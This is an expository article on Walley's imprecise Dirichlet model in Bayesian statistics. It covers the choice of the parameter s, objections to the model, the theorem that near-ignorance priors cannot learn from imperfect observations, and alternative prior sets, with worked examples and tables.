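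One argument for s = 1 begins with the arbitrary choice of which colours to list. Perks's prior has a total weight of 1 however many colours are listed, so by splitting red or "not red" ever more finely, we can move its prediction for Walley's six draws anywhere between 1/7 and 2/7. These are the bounds of the IDM with s = 1. The same splitting can move the predictions of the uniform and Jeffreys priors anywhere between 0 and 1, a range that the IDM cannot cover with any finite s. Bernard considers those two priors unreasonable when there are many categories, so he does not require the IDM to include them.

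A second line of support comes from frequentist statistics, in which statisticians judge a hypothesis by how probable the data would be if it were true. Suppose an experiment produced eight successes and two failures, and we want to test whether the chance of success is at most 1/2. If the experimenter had planned ten trials, the probability of eight or more successes at a chance of 1/2 is 56/1024, or 0.055. If the experimenter had planned to stop at the second failure, the probability of at least eight successes before then is 20/1024, or 0.020. Statisticians also disagree about whether to count the observed result itself or only more extreme ones. In Bernard's comparison, these choices give values from 11/1024 to 56/1024.

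The IDM with s = 1 gives the hypothesis a lower probability of 11/1024 and an upper probability of 56/1024. These bounds therefore cover every convention, and they do not depend on when the experimenter intended to stop. With s = 2 the bounds would be about 0.006 and 0.113. Bernard traces the idea to a 1964 paper by Thatcher, who showed that no single prior reproduces both the lower and the upper frequentist limits for future observations. Reproducing both requires two priors, which are the extreme members of the IDM with s = 1. This result is a good reason not to set s below 1, but anyone who wants more caution can accept it and still prefer s = 2.

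One argument for s = 2 is that the IDM then includes the uniform prior for two categories, which it does not with s = 1. Another concerns averages of numerical data. Suppose that exam marks run from 0 to 100 and each possible mark is a category. Before we see any marks, the IDM's bounds on the average are 0 and 100. If 98 students average 60, we find the bounds for s = 2 by adding two imaginary students who both score 0 or both score 100, which gives 58.8 and 60.8. A natural alternative is a prior that treats every value of the average as equally likely. Bernard shows that we can approximate it with a Dirichlet prior that puts a weight of 1 on the lowest mark, 1 on the highest and almost nothing on those between. The total weight is 2, so the IDM must have s of at least 2 to include this prior.

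In *Analysis of Local or Asymmetric Dependencies in Contingency Tables*, Bernard adopts s = 2 and notes that most earlier arguments for the range from 1 to 2 applied only to two categories. In his later lecture, he calls the problem unsettled and asks for more study of cases with many categories and for a new principle that would set an upper limit on s. The existing arguments mostly identify methods that the model ought to include, so people who disagree about which methods are reasonable will disagree about s.

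Troffaes and colleagues found s = 2 too small in an application to machinery reliability. They considered a system with four redundant components and data on 36 failures, of which 35 involved one component, one involved two, and none involved three or four. Engineers had some prior knowledge, so the analysis capped the prior mean for a triple failure at 0.015. With s = 2, the 36 events reduced the upper bound on the probability that a failure is a triple one by a factor of 19, to about 0.0008. Troffaes and colleagues judged that the model "learns too fast" when an outcome has not yet occurred.

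To fix this, they let s range from 1 to 10. They chose the upper limit by asking how many single failures it would take to halve the upper probability of a multiple failure, and the lower limit by asking how many multiple failures it would take to halve the lower probability of a single one. The upper bound for a triple failure then became 0.0033. Walley's original model leaves t unrestricted, so the corresponding bound with s = 2 would be 2/38, or 0.053, and the example does not count directly against it. Letting s vary would not help in that model, since the largest s always gives the widest bounds. But the example does show that a value of s that gives cautious inferences in a state of near-ignorance can give overconfident ones once someone adds even modest prior knowledge.

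Fixing s commits a person to a belief about how the bag was filled. With s = 2 and two possible colours, for example, a person who claims to know nothing about the bag gives two marbles drawn from it a probability of at least 2/3 of matching. Someone with no information has no evident reason to accept this, and someone who thinks the manufacturer probably mixed the colours evenly has a good reason to reject it. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014), which extends the model to continuous quantities, explains the word "near" in near-ignorance by the modeller's need to supply such a parameter. It also proves that the extended model starts with vacuous predictions and still learns. The modeller cannot avoid choosing s by admitting every value, because the resulting set of priors never learns.

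### Two treatments for newborn babies

Walley's other example in the 1996 paper comes from trials of treatments for newborns whose hearts and lungs were failing. The trials compared conventional therapy with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Walley wanted to know which treatment was more effective, and when doctors should stop assigning babies to treatments at random.

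Lee's calculation uses data on 19 babies. All nine who received ECMO survived, as did six of the ten who received conventional therapy. The calculation uses a separate IDM for each group, with survival and death as the two categories. With s = 2 in each group, the probability that the next baby would survive is between 9/11 and 1 under ECMO, and between 6/12 and 8/12 under conventional therapy. Bernard describes a version with s = 1 in each group, for which the ranges are 9/10 to 1 and 6/11 to 7/11.

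| Quantity | s = 1 in each group | s = 2 in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Survival under ECMO | 0.90 to 1 | 0.82 to 1 |
| Survival under conventional therapy | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Advantage of ECMO for the next baby | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.50 |
| Probability that ECMO has the higher survival rate | 0.946 to 1 | 0.815 to 1 |

The last row shows how much the result can depend on s. With s = 1, the upper probability that ECMO is no better than conventional therapy is 0.054, just above the customary threshold of 0.05. This equals the result of Fisher's exact test, a standard frequentist method for such tables. Bernard notes that the two methods agree whenever s = 1 in each group. With s = 2, this upper probability rises to 0.185, and a cautious statistician would consider the question open.

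The choice of treatment for the next baby is less sensitive. Even with s = 2, the lower probability of survival under ECMO exceeds the upper probability under conventional therapy, so every combination of priors favours ECMO. A doctor concerned only with that baby's survival would have no reason to randomize, although the statistician might still hesitate to declare one treatment superior. *Using imprecise probabilities to address the questions of inference and decision* develops this separation between inference and decision into a protocol for clinical trials. It defines equipoise, the condition under which randomization is acceptable, as failing when the evidence favours one treatment strongly enough that the next patient should decline to be randomized. It illustrates the protocol with a retrospective analysis of a trial of two drugs for nausea after surgery.

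### Objections from the published discussion

The journal printed Walley's paper with comments from other statisticians. Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, list several of the commentators' complaints, some of which Walley shared. One is that the IDM ignores how many different colours have been seen so far. With s = 2, the upper probability that the seventh marble has a new colour is 2/8, whether the first six were all blue or all different colours. Most people would think a new colour more likely in the second case.

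Representation invariance makes this unavoidable. "A new colour" means anything other than the colours already seen, and we can merge those into one category called "old". The record in both cases is then six old and no new, so a model that does not depend on the list of categories must give the same answer. Anyone who thinks the variety of colours is evidence has to give up the principle, as Coolen and Augustin do. They hold that a more detailed record requires more from the same data, and that the detail justifies wider bounds. Their position is persuasive for counting species, where variety is informative, but it brings back the dependence on description that Walley set out to remove.

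A related complaint is that the IDM gives the same bounds to a particular unseen colour as to all unseen colours together. If none of the six marbles was purple, the upper probability that the next one is purple is 2/8, the same as the upper probability that it is any new colour, even though purple is only one of many possibilities. The two upper bounds coincide because the person cannot rule out that purple is the only colour still to be found. Each prior in the set still gives "any new colour" at least as high a probability as "purple", so the person would never prefer a bet on purple to the same bet on any new colour.

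The remaining complaint concerns the first draw. After one marble is drawn, the lower probability that the next will have the same colour is 1/(1 + s), or 1/2 with s = 1 and 1/3 with s = 2. Walley interprets lower probabilities as prices, so a person who began with no idea what was in the bag should now pay up to 50 cents with s = 1, or 33 cents with s = 2, for a ticket worth a euro if the second marble matches. Coolen and Augustin call these values surprisingly high. In their view, any positive value implies a judgement about how many colours the bag contains, because if there were endlessly many, a colour seen once might never appear again.

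A defender can reply that the IDM was never meant to express complete ignorance of the bag's composition, and that some judgement about the composition is needed for one marble to be evidence about the next. That reply justifies a positive value, but not one as high as 1/3. Raising s would lower the value but make every other inference less precise. With s = 9, the value falls to 1/10, but the bounds on red after Walley's six draws widen to 0.07 and 0.67.

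## How imperfect observation stops learning

The IDM learns because a blue marble cannot come from a bag in which every marble is red. If the observer sometimes mistakes red for blue, even at a rate of one in a billion, a report of blue from such a bag is improbable rather than impossible, and the model stops learning. Piatti (2006), in *Learning under Prior Ignorance*, recounts that the problem first appeared in computer simulations in July 2004. He and his colleagues proved the result for the IDM in 2005, then extended it to near-ignorance sets of priors in general in papers published in 2007 and 2009.

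### Latent and manifest variables

A latent variable is one whose values nobody can observe, and a manifest variable is an observable signal of it. In the main example that Piatti and colleagues use, a person's state of health is latent and the result of a diagnostic test is manifest. Let θ be the proportion of ill people in a large population. The test gives a healthy person a positive result with probability ε₁ and an ill person a negative result with probability ε₂. The statistician knows both error rates but not θ, and a person's result depends on θ only through that person's health. The probability of a negative result for someone chosen at random is then

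P(negative | θ) = ε₂·θ + (1 − ε₁)·(1 − θ).

If both error rates are 1%, the probability of a negative result is 0.99 − 0.98θ. It falls from 0.99 in a population where nobody is ill to 0.01 in one where everybody is, but never reaches 0. The probability of a positive result never reaches 0 either, so every sequence of results has a nonzero probability at every value of θ.

Piatti and colleagues argue that nearly all data are imperfect observations. Even when we seem to observe a quantity directly, we have only an observation of its value, and that observation can be wrong. Someone who looks at a marble may misjudge its colour or write down the wrong one.

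### One negative result

Let L(θ) be the likelihood, the probability of the data given θ. Under a single prior, the probability that the next person is ill becomes

P(next is ill | data) = E[θ·L(θ)] / E[L(θ)],

where both expectations are taken under the prior. For a Dirichlet prior with s = 2 and mean t for illness, E[θ] = t and E[θ²] = t(1 + 2t)/3. With 1% errors and one negative result, the formula gives

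(0.99t − 0.98·t(1 + 2t)/3) / (0.99 − 0.98t).

A prior mean of 0.5 falls to 0.1683/0.5, or 0.337, which is almost what a perfect test would give. But a prior mean of 0.9999 falls only to 0.010064/0.010098, or 0.997, whereas a perfect test would lower it to 0.667. The table shows the probability of illness after one negative result for several prior means and error rates.

| Prior mean for illness | No errors | Errors of one in a million | Errors of 1% |
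|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.337 |
| 0.9 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.628 |
| 0.99 | 0.660 | 0.660 | 0.827 |
| 0.9999 | 0.667 | 0.670 | 0.997 |
| 1 − 10^−8 | 0.667 | 0.997 | above 0.999999 |
| Limit as the mean approaches 1 | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |

Someone with a prior mean of 0.9999 has two explanations for the negative result. Either the person tested is ill and the test is wrong, which has probability 0.9999 × 0.01, or the person is healthy and the test is right, which has probability 0.0001 × 0.99. The first explanation, which a perfect test would rule out, is about a hundred times as probable as the second, so the believer blames the test and hardly changes their mind.

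The IDM contains priors with every mean t strictly between 0 and 1. As t approaches 1, the prior concentrates at θ = 1, and E[θL] and E[L] both approach L(1), the probability of the data if everybody is ill. For one negative result L(1) is 0.01, so the ratio E[θL]/E[L] approaches 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the upper probability of illness stays at 1. The same argument works for any sequence of results, because L(1) is always positive, even after 100 negatives, when it is 10^−200. As t approaches 0, E[θL] approaches 0 while E[L] approaches L(0), which is positive, so the lower probability of illness stays at 0.

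### The general theorem

The medical example relies on two facts: the set contains priors that concentrate at the extremes, and the likelihood is positive there. Theorem 2 of the 2009 paper by Piatti and colleagues generalizes this to any bounded quantity f that depends continuously on the chances. Let f_max be the largest value of f, and suppose that:

- before the data, the upper expectation of f over the set of priors is f_max;
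- the likelihood is positive at every point where f equals f_max, and continuous near those points.

Then the upper expectation of f after the data is still f_max. The same holds for the lower expectation and the smallest value of f. Corollary 3 combines the two results. If the likelihood is continuous and positive for all values of the chances, every quantity with vacuous bounds before the data still has vacuous bounds afterwards.

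The proof has four steps for the upper bound.

1. Since the upper expectation of f is f_max, the set contains a sequence of priors under which the expectation of f approaches f_max.
2. These priors concentrate where f is large. Choose a small number δ, and let A be the region where f is at least f_max − δ. Outside A, f falls short of its maximum by more than δ, so the prior weight there is at most (f_max − E[f])/δ. This approaches 0 along the sequence.
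3. If δ is small enough, the likelihood is at least some positive number c throughout A. Let L_max be its largest value anywhere. Conditioning on the data can then multiply the odds against A by at most L_max/c.
4. That factor is fixed once we have the data, while the prior odds against A approach 0 along the sequence. The posterior odds against A therefore approach 0 too, and the posterior expectation of f is eventually as close to f_max as we like.

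In the medical example, one negative result is at most 99 times as probable under one value of θ as under another. A hundred negatives can therefore multiply the odds against widespread illness by at most 99^100, or about 10^200, but the set contains priors for which those odds start at 10^−300.

The theorem does not assume Dirichlet distributions, so near-ignorance sets of other priors have the same problem. The problem also arises when the signal is a continuous measurement instead of a category. Piatti and colleagues consider a measurement that is normally distributed within each category. For example, a blood marker might average 5 units in healthy people and 9 in ill people. Since a normal density is positive everywhere, any reading could come from either group, and again the likelihood never reaches 0.

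Uncertainty about the error rates does not help either. Piatti and colleagues (2005) let the error rate vary from one observation to the next and describe it by a continuous probability density between 0 and 1. The predictions remain vacuous, even if the density is concentrated near 0. Corollary 3 also covers a statistician who is 99.9% sure that the test is perfect and assigns the remaining 0.1% to a 1% error rate. If everybody is ill, the probability of n negatives is then 0.001 × 0.01^n. This is positive, so the statistician cannot learn from the test without being certain that it is perfect.

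Corollary 3 applies only to quantities whose bounds were vacuous at the start, so the data can still change other bounds, and may widen them. With s = 2, the IDM initially gives "the next person is ill and the one after is healthy" a probability between 0 and 1/6. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 tests with a 1% error rate are positive. Under a prior with mean 0.5, the probability of this event rises to almost 1/4, the maximum for any θ. Under priors with means close enough to 0 or 1, it stays close to 0. The bounds have widened to almost the full range from 0 to 1/4, so the model has lost nearly all the information it had about this event.

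### No sample is large enough for every prior

Each person whose prior belongs to the IDM can learn from an imperfect test. With 1% errors, the long-run proportion of positive results is 0.01 + 0.98θ, which reveals θ. Every Dirichlet prior in the set has a positive density at all values strictly between 0 and 1, so its posterior concentrates on the true value as results accumulate. Two statements that sound alike therefore need separating:

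- For every prior in the set, there is a sample size large enough to bring its prediction close to the truth. This is true.
- There is a sample size large enough to bring the predictions of all the priors close to the truth. This is false if the test can make errors in both directions.

Mathematicians call the first kind of convergence pointwise and the second uniform. The bounds of a credal set narrow only if its members converge uniformly, because the bounds at each sample size depend on whichever priors are most extreme at that size.

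We can see the difference by counting how many negative results in a row it takes to bring the probability of illness below 1/2. The counts below are for s = 2.

| Prior mean for illness | Negatives needed, no errors | Negatives needed, errors of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9999 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 − 10^−6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 − 10^−8 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 − 10^−10 | 2 | 6 |
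| 1 − 10^−100 | 2 | 52 |

With a perfect test, the probability of illness after n negatives is 2t/(n + 2), so two negatives bring it below 1/2 for every prior in the set. With a 1% error rate, moving the prior mean a hundred times closer to 1 adds about one to the number needed. Each person in the table needs only a modest number of negatives, and 52 are enough even for the one with a prior mean of 1 − 10^−100. But the number needed has no upper limit across the set. After 100 negatives, the probability of illness is still above 0.9999 for a prior mean of 1 − 10^−200.

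The priors that prevent learning are so extreme that an ordinary plot does not show their effect. Piatti and colleagues consider a case with two categories, a 20% error rate, and 35 observations, of which 12 indicate the first category. When they plot that category's posterior probability against its prior mean from 0 to 1, the curve seems to reach a maximum of about 0.34. It actually goes on to reach 1, but the rise is visible only when they enlarge the range of prior means from 0.99999 to 1. A statistician who computed the bounds from a grid of a thousand prior means would miss this rise and conclude that the model had learned.

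### Which errors prevent learning in the IDM

Some imperfect observations still rule something out. Suppose we have observed some categorical signals and want to predict the next latent category. For the IDM, Theorem 7 of the 2009 paper gives exact conditions for learning in terms of the emission matrix, a table of the probability of each signal given each latent category.

- If the matrix has no zeros, the lower and upper probabilities of every category remain 0 and 1.
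- The upper probability of a category falls below 1 if and only if we have observed at least one signal that the category cannot produce.
- The lower probability of a category rises above 0 if and only if we have observed at least one signal that only this category can produce.

The proof relies on writing the prediction as an average. If we knew that a of the N people tested were ill, the probability that the next person is ill would be (a + s·t)/(N + s). Since we do not know a, we average this over every possible assignment of illness and health to the N people, weighting each assignment by its posterior probability. As t approaches 1, the posterior probability that all N people are ill also approaches 1, provided that the test results have a positive probability in that case. The average then approaches (N + s)/(N + s) = 1. If an ill person could not have produced one of the results, at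 least one of the N people is healthy, and the average stays below 1.

Suppose that a test never gives a healthy person a positive result but misses 1% of ill people. Each positive result must then come from an ill person, so positives raise the lower probability of illness. The upper probability stays at 1, because any number of negative results would still have a nonzero probability if everybody were ill. If 300 of 1,000 people test positive, the probability that the next person is ill therefore lies between about 0.30 and 1. This upper bound is odd, given that 700 people tested negative on a test that misses only one case in a hundred.

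With more than two categories, the model can learn some distinctions and not others. For example, an observer who sometimes confuses red with orange but always recognizes blue looks at ten marbles and reports four as blue and six as red or orange. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is blue lies between 4/12 and 6/12, just as with perfect observation. The probability of red lies between 0 and 8/12, and so does that of orange, because the six marbles could all be red or all be orange.

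Perfect observation corresponds to an emission matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each signal rules out every category but one. Piatti and colleagues show that, if every category has some chance of being correctly reported, this is the only matrix with which the IDM can learn about every category. Perfectly observed data have a likelihood of zero wherever the proportion of an observed colour is zero, so the general theorem's condition that the likelihood be positive fails at those extremes.

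### Treating observations as perfect

Statisticians usually ignore rare errors. With a single prior, this is a reasonable approximation. In the first row of the earlier table, replacing a perfect test with one that has 1% errors changes the answer only from 0.333 to 0.337. The same approximation can fail for a set of priors.

It fails because the answer depends on how the error rate ε compares with the distance of the prior mean from 1. If we write d for that distance, 1 − t, and both d and ε are small, the probability of illness after one negative result is approximately

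1 − d / (3(d + ε)).

This is close to 2/3, the answer for a perfect test, when ε is much smaller than d, and close to 1 when ε is much larger. With a single prior, d is fixed, so a small enough error rate has little effect. But the IDM includes every positive d, so for any positive error rate, some of its priors have a much smaller d. Piatti and colleagues conclude that we should judge the size of an observation error relative to the weakness of the prior beliefs.

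The bounds therefore jump when the error rate reaches zero. Cattaneo illustrates this in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities* with nine trials and seven reported successes. With s = 1, the lower probability of success on the next trial is 0.7 if the reports are certainly correct, and 0 if they have any positive error rate. Cattaneo proves that inferences from a single prior change continuously with the model as long as the prior gives the data a positive probability. For a set of priors, continuity is guaranteed only if the lower probability of the data is positive. When observations are perfect, the IDM gives these data a lower probability of 0, so its bounds are not guaranteed to change continuously.

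The jump also depends on the updating rule. It occurs under regular extension, the rule usually used with the IDM. Natural extension, a stricter rule, returns vacuous bounds whenever the lower probability of the data is 0. Cattaneo finds no jump under natural extension in his example, because the lower probability of success is 0 even with perfect observation. The IDM can therefore learn only if the data are error-free and are updated on by regular extension.

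Piatti and colleagues examine three ways to avoid the problem by modelling the test results instead of people's health. The most careful one accounts for the test's error rates. With 1% errors, the long-run proportion of positive results must lie between 0.01 and 0.99, so the statistician rescales the IDM's priors to that range. Every sequence of results still has a nonzero probability for every proportion in the range. The bounds on the probability that the next result is positive therefore stay at 0.01 and 0.99, and the statistician cannot learn to predict even the test's results.

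A second approach applies the ordinary IDM to the test results, then uses the error rates to work back to the probability of illness. This can give impossible answers. Suppose a test that is wrong 20% of the time gives ten negative results in a row. With s = 2, the IDM puts the probability that the next result is positive between 0 and 1/6. But in the long run, such a test would give 20% positives even if nobody were ill. Correcting for the errors therefore gives a probability of illness between −0.33 and −0.06.

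The remaining approach applies the IDM to the results as if they were the facts. Piatti and colleagues say that most users of the model do this and often get useful answers, but that it is hard to justify. One defence is that some users care only about the records. A clerk who has to predict how many forms will say "positive" does not need to model who is ill. If the clerk knows nothing about how the test works, the ordinary IDM is a coherent model of the forms. The defence does not extend to someone who knows the error rates, because they know that some of the IDM's priors are concentrated on proportions that those rates make impossible.

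It also doesn't help someone who wants to know about illness. If nobody in a population is ill, 1,000 tests with a 1% error rate should produce about ten positives. With s = 2, the IDM would then put the probability of illness between 0.010 and 0.012, which excludes the true value of 0. A single prior that ignores the errors gives an answer that is wrong by about the same amount, but only the IDM's interval is meant to mark the limits of what any reasonable person could believe.

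### Is near-ignorance unfit for real statistics?

In their 2007 paper, Piatti and colleagues saw "little hope" of basing objective statistical inference on any form of prior ignorance. The 2009 paper is more guarded. It calls the results strong evidence against using near-ignorance in real problems, but describes the model's practical success as a paradox that needs further research. Near-ignorance has remained in use since then. The model in *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability*, published five years later, assumes that the statistician observes each value directly.

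The theorem establishes that anyone who starts out vacuous about the next outcome, admits that any observation might be wrong, and updates by conditioning every prior in the set must still report bounds of 0 and 1 after a million tests. It is hard to deny that an observation might be wrong, because the IDM can learn only if errors are impossible, and not just rare.

The case against the model's practical use is weaker, because nobody would defend the priors that keep the bounds vacuous. Someone with a prior mean of 1 − 10^−200 is more certain that everyone is ill than anyone has reason to be of any empirical claim. Cattaneo notes that the data almost refute such priors, since the observations had a minute probability under them. But Piatti and colleagues point out that we cannot remove these priors without giving up near-ignorance, because the initial bounds reach 0 and 1 only if the set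 contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty.

For two categories, Piatti offers a possible explanation for the paradox. If errors are rare enough, a set that omits only the most extreme priors gives nearly the same bounds as the IDM with perfect data. People who apply the IDM to real data would then get sensible answers because they are in effect using the smaller set. But the smaller set is not vacuous about the next outcome, so their success does not show that anyone can learn from imperfect data after starting in near-ignorance. It also gives no assurance when errors are more common. Cattaneo (2013), in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods*, cites these theorems when he calls the IDM "highly non-robust" to some aspects of the statistical model. This weakens one of the main arguments for using sets of priors, that their conclusions depend less on doubtful assumptions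 than those of a single prior. Although the IDM requires no choice of prior mean, its conclusions depend entirely on the assumption that the data contain no errors.

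## Other sets of priors and what they give up

The IDM cannot learn from imperfect data because its prior means come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. Several other models avoid this problem, or address other criticisms of the IDM, by using a different set of priors or none. Most of them lack some property that Walley wanted in a model of ignorance.

### Keeping prior means away from 0 and 1

The simplest change is to leave out the most extreme priors. Suppose we keep s = 2 for the medical test with 1% errors but allow only prior means for illness between ε and 1 − ε, for some small ε > 0. The table shows the upper probability that the next person is ill after a run of negative results.

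| Negative results | IDM | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 10^−100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 − 10^−100 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.827 | 0.997 | above 0.9999 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.169 | above 0.9999 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The restricted sets allow learning because, unlike the IDM, each has a slowest prior, the one with mean 1 − ε, and enough negative results will change even that one. But they are no longer near-ignorant, a trade-off that Benavoli and Zaffalon describe in *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors* (2011).

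The loss can be tiny, since with ε = 10^−100 no practical bet could distinguish the initial bounds from 0 and 1. But someone has to choose ε, and the choice matters in small samples. After one negative result, the upper probability is 0.827 if ε is 0.01 and 0.997 if ε is 0.0001. The restriction also violates the embedding principle. If every category must have a prior mean of at least 0.01, dividing "healthy" into "never ill" and "recovered" raises the lower probability of being healthy from 0.01 to 0.02.

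Restricted prior means can also express real knowledge, which the data may contradict. Suppose we expect between 1% and 10% of marbles to be red, but nine of the first ten are. With s = 2, the bounds on the probability of red are only 0.015 apart, the same distance as if one of the ten had been red. If s can be anything from 1 to 10, the bounds are 0.46 and 0.83 after nine reds, but 0.055 and 0.10 after one. Troffaes and colleagues call the wider interval after nine reds a sign of prior-data conflict, and they consider it an advantage of letting s vary.

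### Ignorance about a number

Benavoli and Zaffalon extend near-ignorance to exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal distribution for measurements, the Poisson for counts and the binomial for yes-or-no outcomes. The standard prior for such a family acts like n₀ earlier observations with an average of y₀. After n real observations with an average of y, the expected value of the next one is

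(n₀·y₀ + n·y)/(n₀ + n).

For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the Dirichlet formula with n₀ = s and y₀ = t.

They set four requirements. The inferences must be coherent. Before any data, the bounds on the mean must be vacuous. Any data must move at least one bound. As data accumulate, the bounds must converge on the answer a flat prior would give. They prove that a set of these priors meets all four requirements if and only if y₀ can take every possible value, n₀ is positive but never exceeds some limit, and the product n₀·|y₀| never exceeds a constant c.

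Suppose we use scales to measure the difference in weight between two marbles. The difference may be positive or negative, and the measurement errors have a variance of 1. A hundred readings average 5 grams. If n₀ is always 1 and y₀ can be any number, we learn nothing. A prior with y₀ = 100,500, for example, gives an expected difference of (100,500 + 500)/101 = 1,000 grams, and larger values of y₀ push it higher still. If instead n₀ can be any positive number up to 1 but n₀·|y₀| can be at most 2, a prior centred on 100,500 must count for less than 0.00002 of an observation. The bounds on the expected difference become 4.93 and 5.02 grams.

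The same conditions work for counts. If a machine has 30 faults in 10 days, and we again limit n₀ to 1 and the product n₀y₀ to 2, the expected number of faults per day lies between 30/11 ≈ 2.7 and 32/10 = 3.2. For yes-or-no outcomes, y₀ is always less than 1, so limiting n₀ also limits the product. The IDM can therefore keep s fixed while its prior means vary freely.

Benavoli and Zaffalon prove that, when observation is imperfect, these sets can combine near-ignorance with learning only if the mean can be any real number. The proof assumes conditions that guarantee convergence for each individual prior. With yes-or-no outcomes, both bounds on the mean stay vacuous. With counts, the upper bound can fall, but the lower bound stays at 0 whatever the data.

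In the weighing example, suppose a clerk who copies the readings adds another error with variance 1. The total variance is then 2, and the bounds widen only slightly, to 4.86 and 5.04. The latent-variable theorem does not apply because a difference in weight has no largest possible value at which priors could concentrate. The likelihood of the readings also approaches 0 as the proposed difference grows, which has the same effect as the exact zero at the corner of the simplex in the IDM with perfect data.

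Even this model includes some prior information about the difference. Before any readings, the upper probability that the difference lies between 0 and 1 gram is only 0.38, because no prior in the set has a variance below 1. The model's constants also depend on the units, so someone who switches to milligrams must convert the constants to keep the same beliefs.

Walley's bounded derivative model admits every continuous density whose logarithm has a slope below a fixed limit, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a family of priors. According to Benavoli and Zaffalon, it meets the same four requirements, but its bounds can be hard to compute.

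### Spinning a wheel

Coolen and Augustin replace the set of priors with an assumption about the next observation. They imagine a wheel divided into one segment for each colour, with the sizes and order of the segments unknown. Each draw is a spin, and we mark where the pointer stops. After n draws, the marks divide the wheel into n gaps, and the model assumes that the next spin is equally likely to land in any gap.

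Since each colour occupies a single segment, marks of the same colour must be next to each other. Walley's six draws produced one red, three blues and two greens. The three blue marks enclose two gaps, which must both be blue, so the lower probability of blue is 2/6. The gaps on either side of the blue marks might also be blue, so the upper probability is 4/6. Red has only one mark, which encloses no gap, so its lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 2/6.

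The method answers several complaints about the IDM. After one draw, the lower probability that the next marble has the same colour is 0. The upper probability of a new colour also depends on how many colours have been seen. If all six marbles had been blue, it would be 1/6. After Walley's draws it is 3/6, because a new colour could fill each of the three gaps between differently coloured marks. After six different colours it is 1. A particular unseen colour, such as purple, has an upper probability of only 1/6, since it can fill only one gap. *Multinomial nonparametric predictive inference with sub-categories* (Coolen and Augustin, 2007) also gives bounds for a known number of colours. If the bag contains exactly four colours, only one remains unseen after Walley's draws, and the upper probability of a new colour falls from 3/6 to 1/6.

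These answers depend on how we record the data. Suppose three draws produce yellow, blue and white. We want the probability that the next marble is red or yellow. If we record blue and white together as "other", the gap between their marks must belong to "other", and the bounds are 0 and 2/3. If we record them separately, that gap could be red and the other two gaps could be yellow, so the bounds are 0 and 1. The IDM with s = 1 gives 1/4 and 1/2 in both cases.

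The model allows learning, because after n draws the bounds on any colour seen at least once are at most 2/n apart. Besides representation invariance, it gives up all statements about the chances, such as the probability that most of the marbles are red. It also works only if the observer can assign every draw to its category with certainty, so it does not solve the problem of the imperfect medical test.

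In *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex*, Mangili and Benavoli (2013) recover some of these bounds from a set of priors. A Dirichlet distribution arises when we divide several independent positive quantities by their sum. Mangili and Benavoli get a larger family by letting those quantities have different scales. One of their models gives a category seen n_j times in N draws a lower probability of max(0, (n_j − s)/N) and an upper probability of min(1, (n_j + s)/N). The next table compares the three models, with s = 1 for those that use it.

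| Event | IDM | Mangili and Benavoli | Coolen and Augustin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, after Walley's six draws | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0 to 0.33 | 0 to 0.33 |
| Purple, after the same draws | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Any new colour, after the same draws | 0 to 0.14 | 0 to 0.17 | 0 to 0.50 |
| Second marble matches the first | 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Mangili and Benavoli's model keeps symmetry, embedding and representation invariance, so the variety of colours cannot count as evidence in it. Another of their models drops representation invariance. After Walley's draws, it gives red an upper probability of 2/6 if we record blue and green separately, and 1.5/6 if we record them as "not red". Both models are near-ignorant about the chances, so the latent-variable theorem applies, and neither can learn from an imperfect test.

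### Many models satisfy the same principles

More than one model can satisfy Walley's principles, so the principles alone do not justify the IDM. De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz (2015), in *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, study which other models the principles allow. They define an inference system as a rule that supplies predictions for every list of categories, and examine two requirements.

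Representation insensitivity means that predictions do not change when we merge, rename or swap categories. It combines representation invariance with symmetry. Specificity means that if we learn only that the next marble is red or green, we can ignore all earlier draws of other colours. After Walley's six draws, we would use only the one red and two greens, and the IDM with s = 2 would give bounds of 1/5 and 3/5 on the probability of red.

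De Cooman and colleagues prove that infinitely many inference systems satisfy both requirements. The table shows six of them, with s = 2 for those that use s. "Skeptical" systems assume that colours not yet seen will never appear. The last system takes the wider of the bounds from the skeptically cautious system and the IDM.

| System | Red, seen once in six draws | Purple, never seen in six draws | Red, seen in all six draws |
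|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly vacuous | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Skeptically cautious | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IDM | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Skeptical IDM | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| Haldane | 0.167 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 1 |

The nearly vacuous system satisfies both requirements but never learns, so the requirements do not guarantee learning. The combined system disproves Bernard's conjecture that the IDM might be the most cautious system for a given lower probability that the second marble matches the first. It has the same lower probability as the IDM, 1/3, but its bounds on red after Walley's draws are much wider.

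To single out the IDM, de Cooman and colleagues add a third requirement, which they call concave surprise. They measure surprise at an event by the lower probability of its opposite, and require each further sighting of a colour to reduce the surprise at seeing it again by at least as much as the previous sighting did. The combined system fails this requirement because the first sighting removes all the surprise. With the requirement added, the IDM's bounds on the next draw are the most cautious possible for a given s. This characterizes the IDM precisely but justifies it only weakly, because the requirement came from comparing graphs of the systems, not from an independent argument about ignorance.

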